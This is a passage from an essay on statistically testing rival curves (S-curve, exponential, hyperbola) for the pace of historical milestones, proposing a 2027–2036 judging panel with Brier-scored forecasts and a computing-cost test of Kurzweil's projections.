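One new interval is only weak evidence for or against a curve, and a dispute about the milestone's date can outweigh it. Suppose that intervals scatter around each curve by the same factor of 1.45. A 28-year interval is then about five times as likely under the original S-curve as under the exponential, and twice as likely under the S-curve as under the hyperbola. If the milestone was deep learning in 2012 instead, the interval was 17 years, which is ten times as likely under the hyperbola as under the S-curve.

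More intervals would help, though the number needed depends on the question. An accelerating schedule is easy to test because it predicts milestones in quick succession. The exponential fitted to Modis's five most recent intervals puts the next milestone around 2036 and another about six years later. Modis's refitted S-curve puts them around 2051 and 2090. Two decades without a milestone would be strong evidence against the exponential, while two great milestones by the early 2040s would be equally strong evidence against the S-curve.

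The claim that change has begun to slow is much harder to test. Modis expects 27 to 29 years between AI and the next milestone, and a steady pace would give 28. The following interval would be 35 to 40 years on his curve and 28 at a steady pace, but that difference is no larger than the usual scatter. A clear answer probably won't be possible until the interval after that, in the twenty-second century. Until then, milestones can refute a fast acceleration but can't show whether the pace is steady or slowing.

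Splitting history into smaller events would give a larger sample, but those events would not be the milestones that the curves describe. Each curve would need a new fit, and whoever chose the events would have more chances to influence the result. Measured series such as costs are a better source of extra evidence, though they test a different claim.

### A forecast for 2027 to 2036

A test that starts now could still avoid the old mistakes. The question would be whether at least one new milestone as important as the great ones of the past will arrive between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036. The following terms would let people who disagree about the curves agree on the answer.

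- In 2027, a research group that has published no forecast collects candidate events since 1450 from ten general chronologies, in at least five languages. It keeps those that appear in two or more.
- Thirty historians, scientists and engineers, drawn by lot, rate the events in random order. Nobody tells them about the curves or the purpose of the exercise.
- An event qualifies if two-thirds of the judges rank it above at least two of these five: the printing press, the steam engine, electricity, nuclear energy and the Internet.
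- The judges also sort related events into groups, and each group counts once. New AI systems belong to the existing AI group unless two-thirds of the judges separate them.
- A milestone's date is the year in which 100 million people first use it. If people don't use it directly, the date is that of the first working demonstration.
- The group publishes the resulting list, refits every curve to it and records each curve's probability before the end of 2027.
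- A new panel repeats the exercise in 2037 under the same rules, and another does so in 2047 to catch anything that people were slow to recognise. Both results stay on the record.
- If nothing qualifies, the group records the wait as unfinished.

The rough probabilities below use Modis's present dates, with AI in 2023 and the usual scatter. They would change if the 2027 panel rejected AI or dated it differently. The last two columns give the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an arrival as 1 and no arrival as 0. Lower is better, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

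| Forecast | Next milestone | Chance by end of 2036 | Score if one arrives | Score if none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola refitted with AI | about 2033 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Exponential through the last five intervals | about 2036 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Modis's refitted S-curve | 2050–52 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 |
| Same as the last interval | 2051 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.001 |

If the panel decides that AI is not a milestone, the wait that began in 1995 has not ended. The original S-curve would then give a chance of about 40 per cent, and a repeat of the 45-year interval would give about 30 per cent.

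The dating rule is the weakest part of this test, because the threshold of 100 million users is arbitrary and a discovery such as the structure of DNA has no users. Another rule might be as good, but it has to be chosen before the decade starts and applied to the old milestones too. The judges may also favour recent events. To measure that bias, the test could include runners-up from earlier decades and compare the 2027 and 2037 panels' ratings of them.

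Computing allows a much sharper test over the same period. The test would measure how many 8-bit calculations per second $1,000 buys in 2036, in 2023 dollars. It would use prices available to ordinary customers and exclude the "sparse" counting that doubles a chip's advertised speed. Growth of 30 per cent a year from Kurzweil's 2023 figure gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, while his formula gives about 5 × 10²⁰, more than 100,000 times as many. Even if the noise is estimated from memory-chip prices, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives an error of only a factor of about 65 in either direction. One measurement in 2036 could therefore separate the two computing forecasts, whereas the milestone panel might still disagree about what to count.
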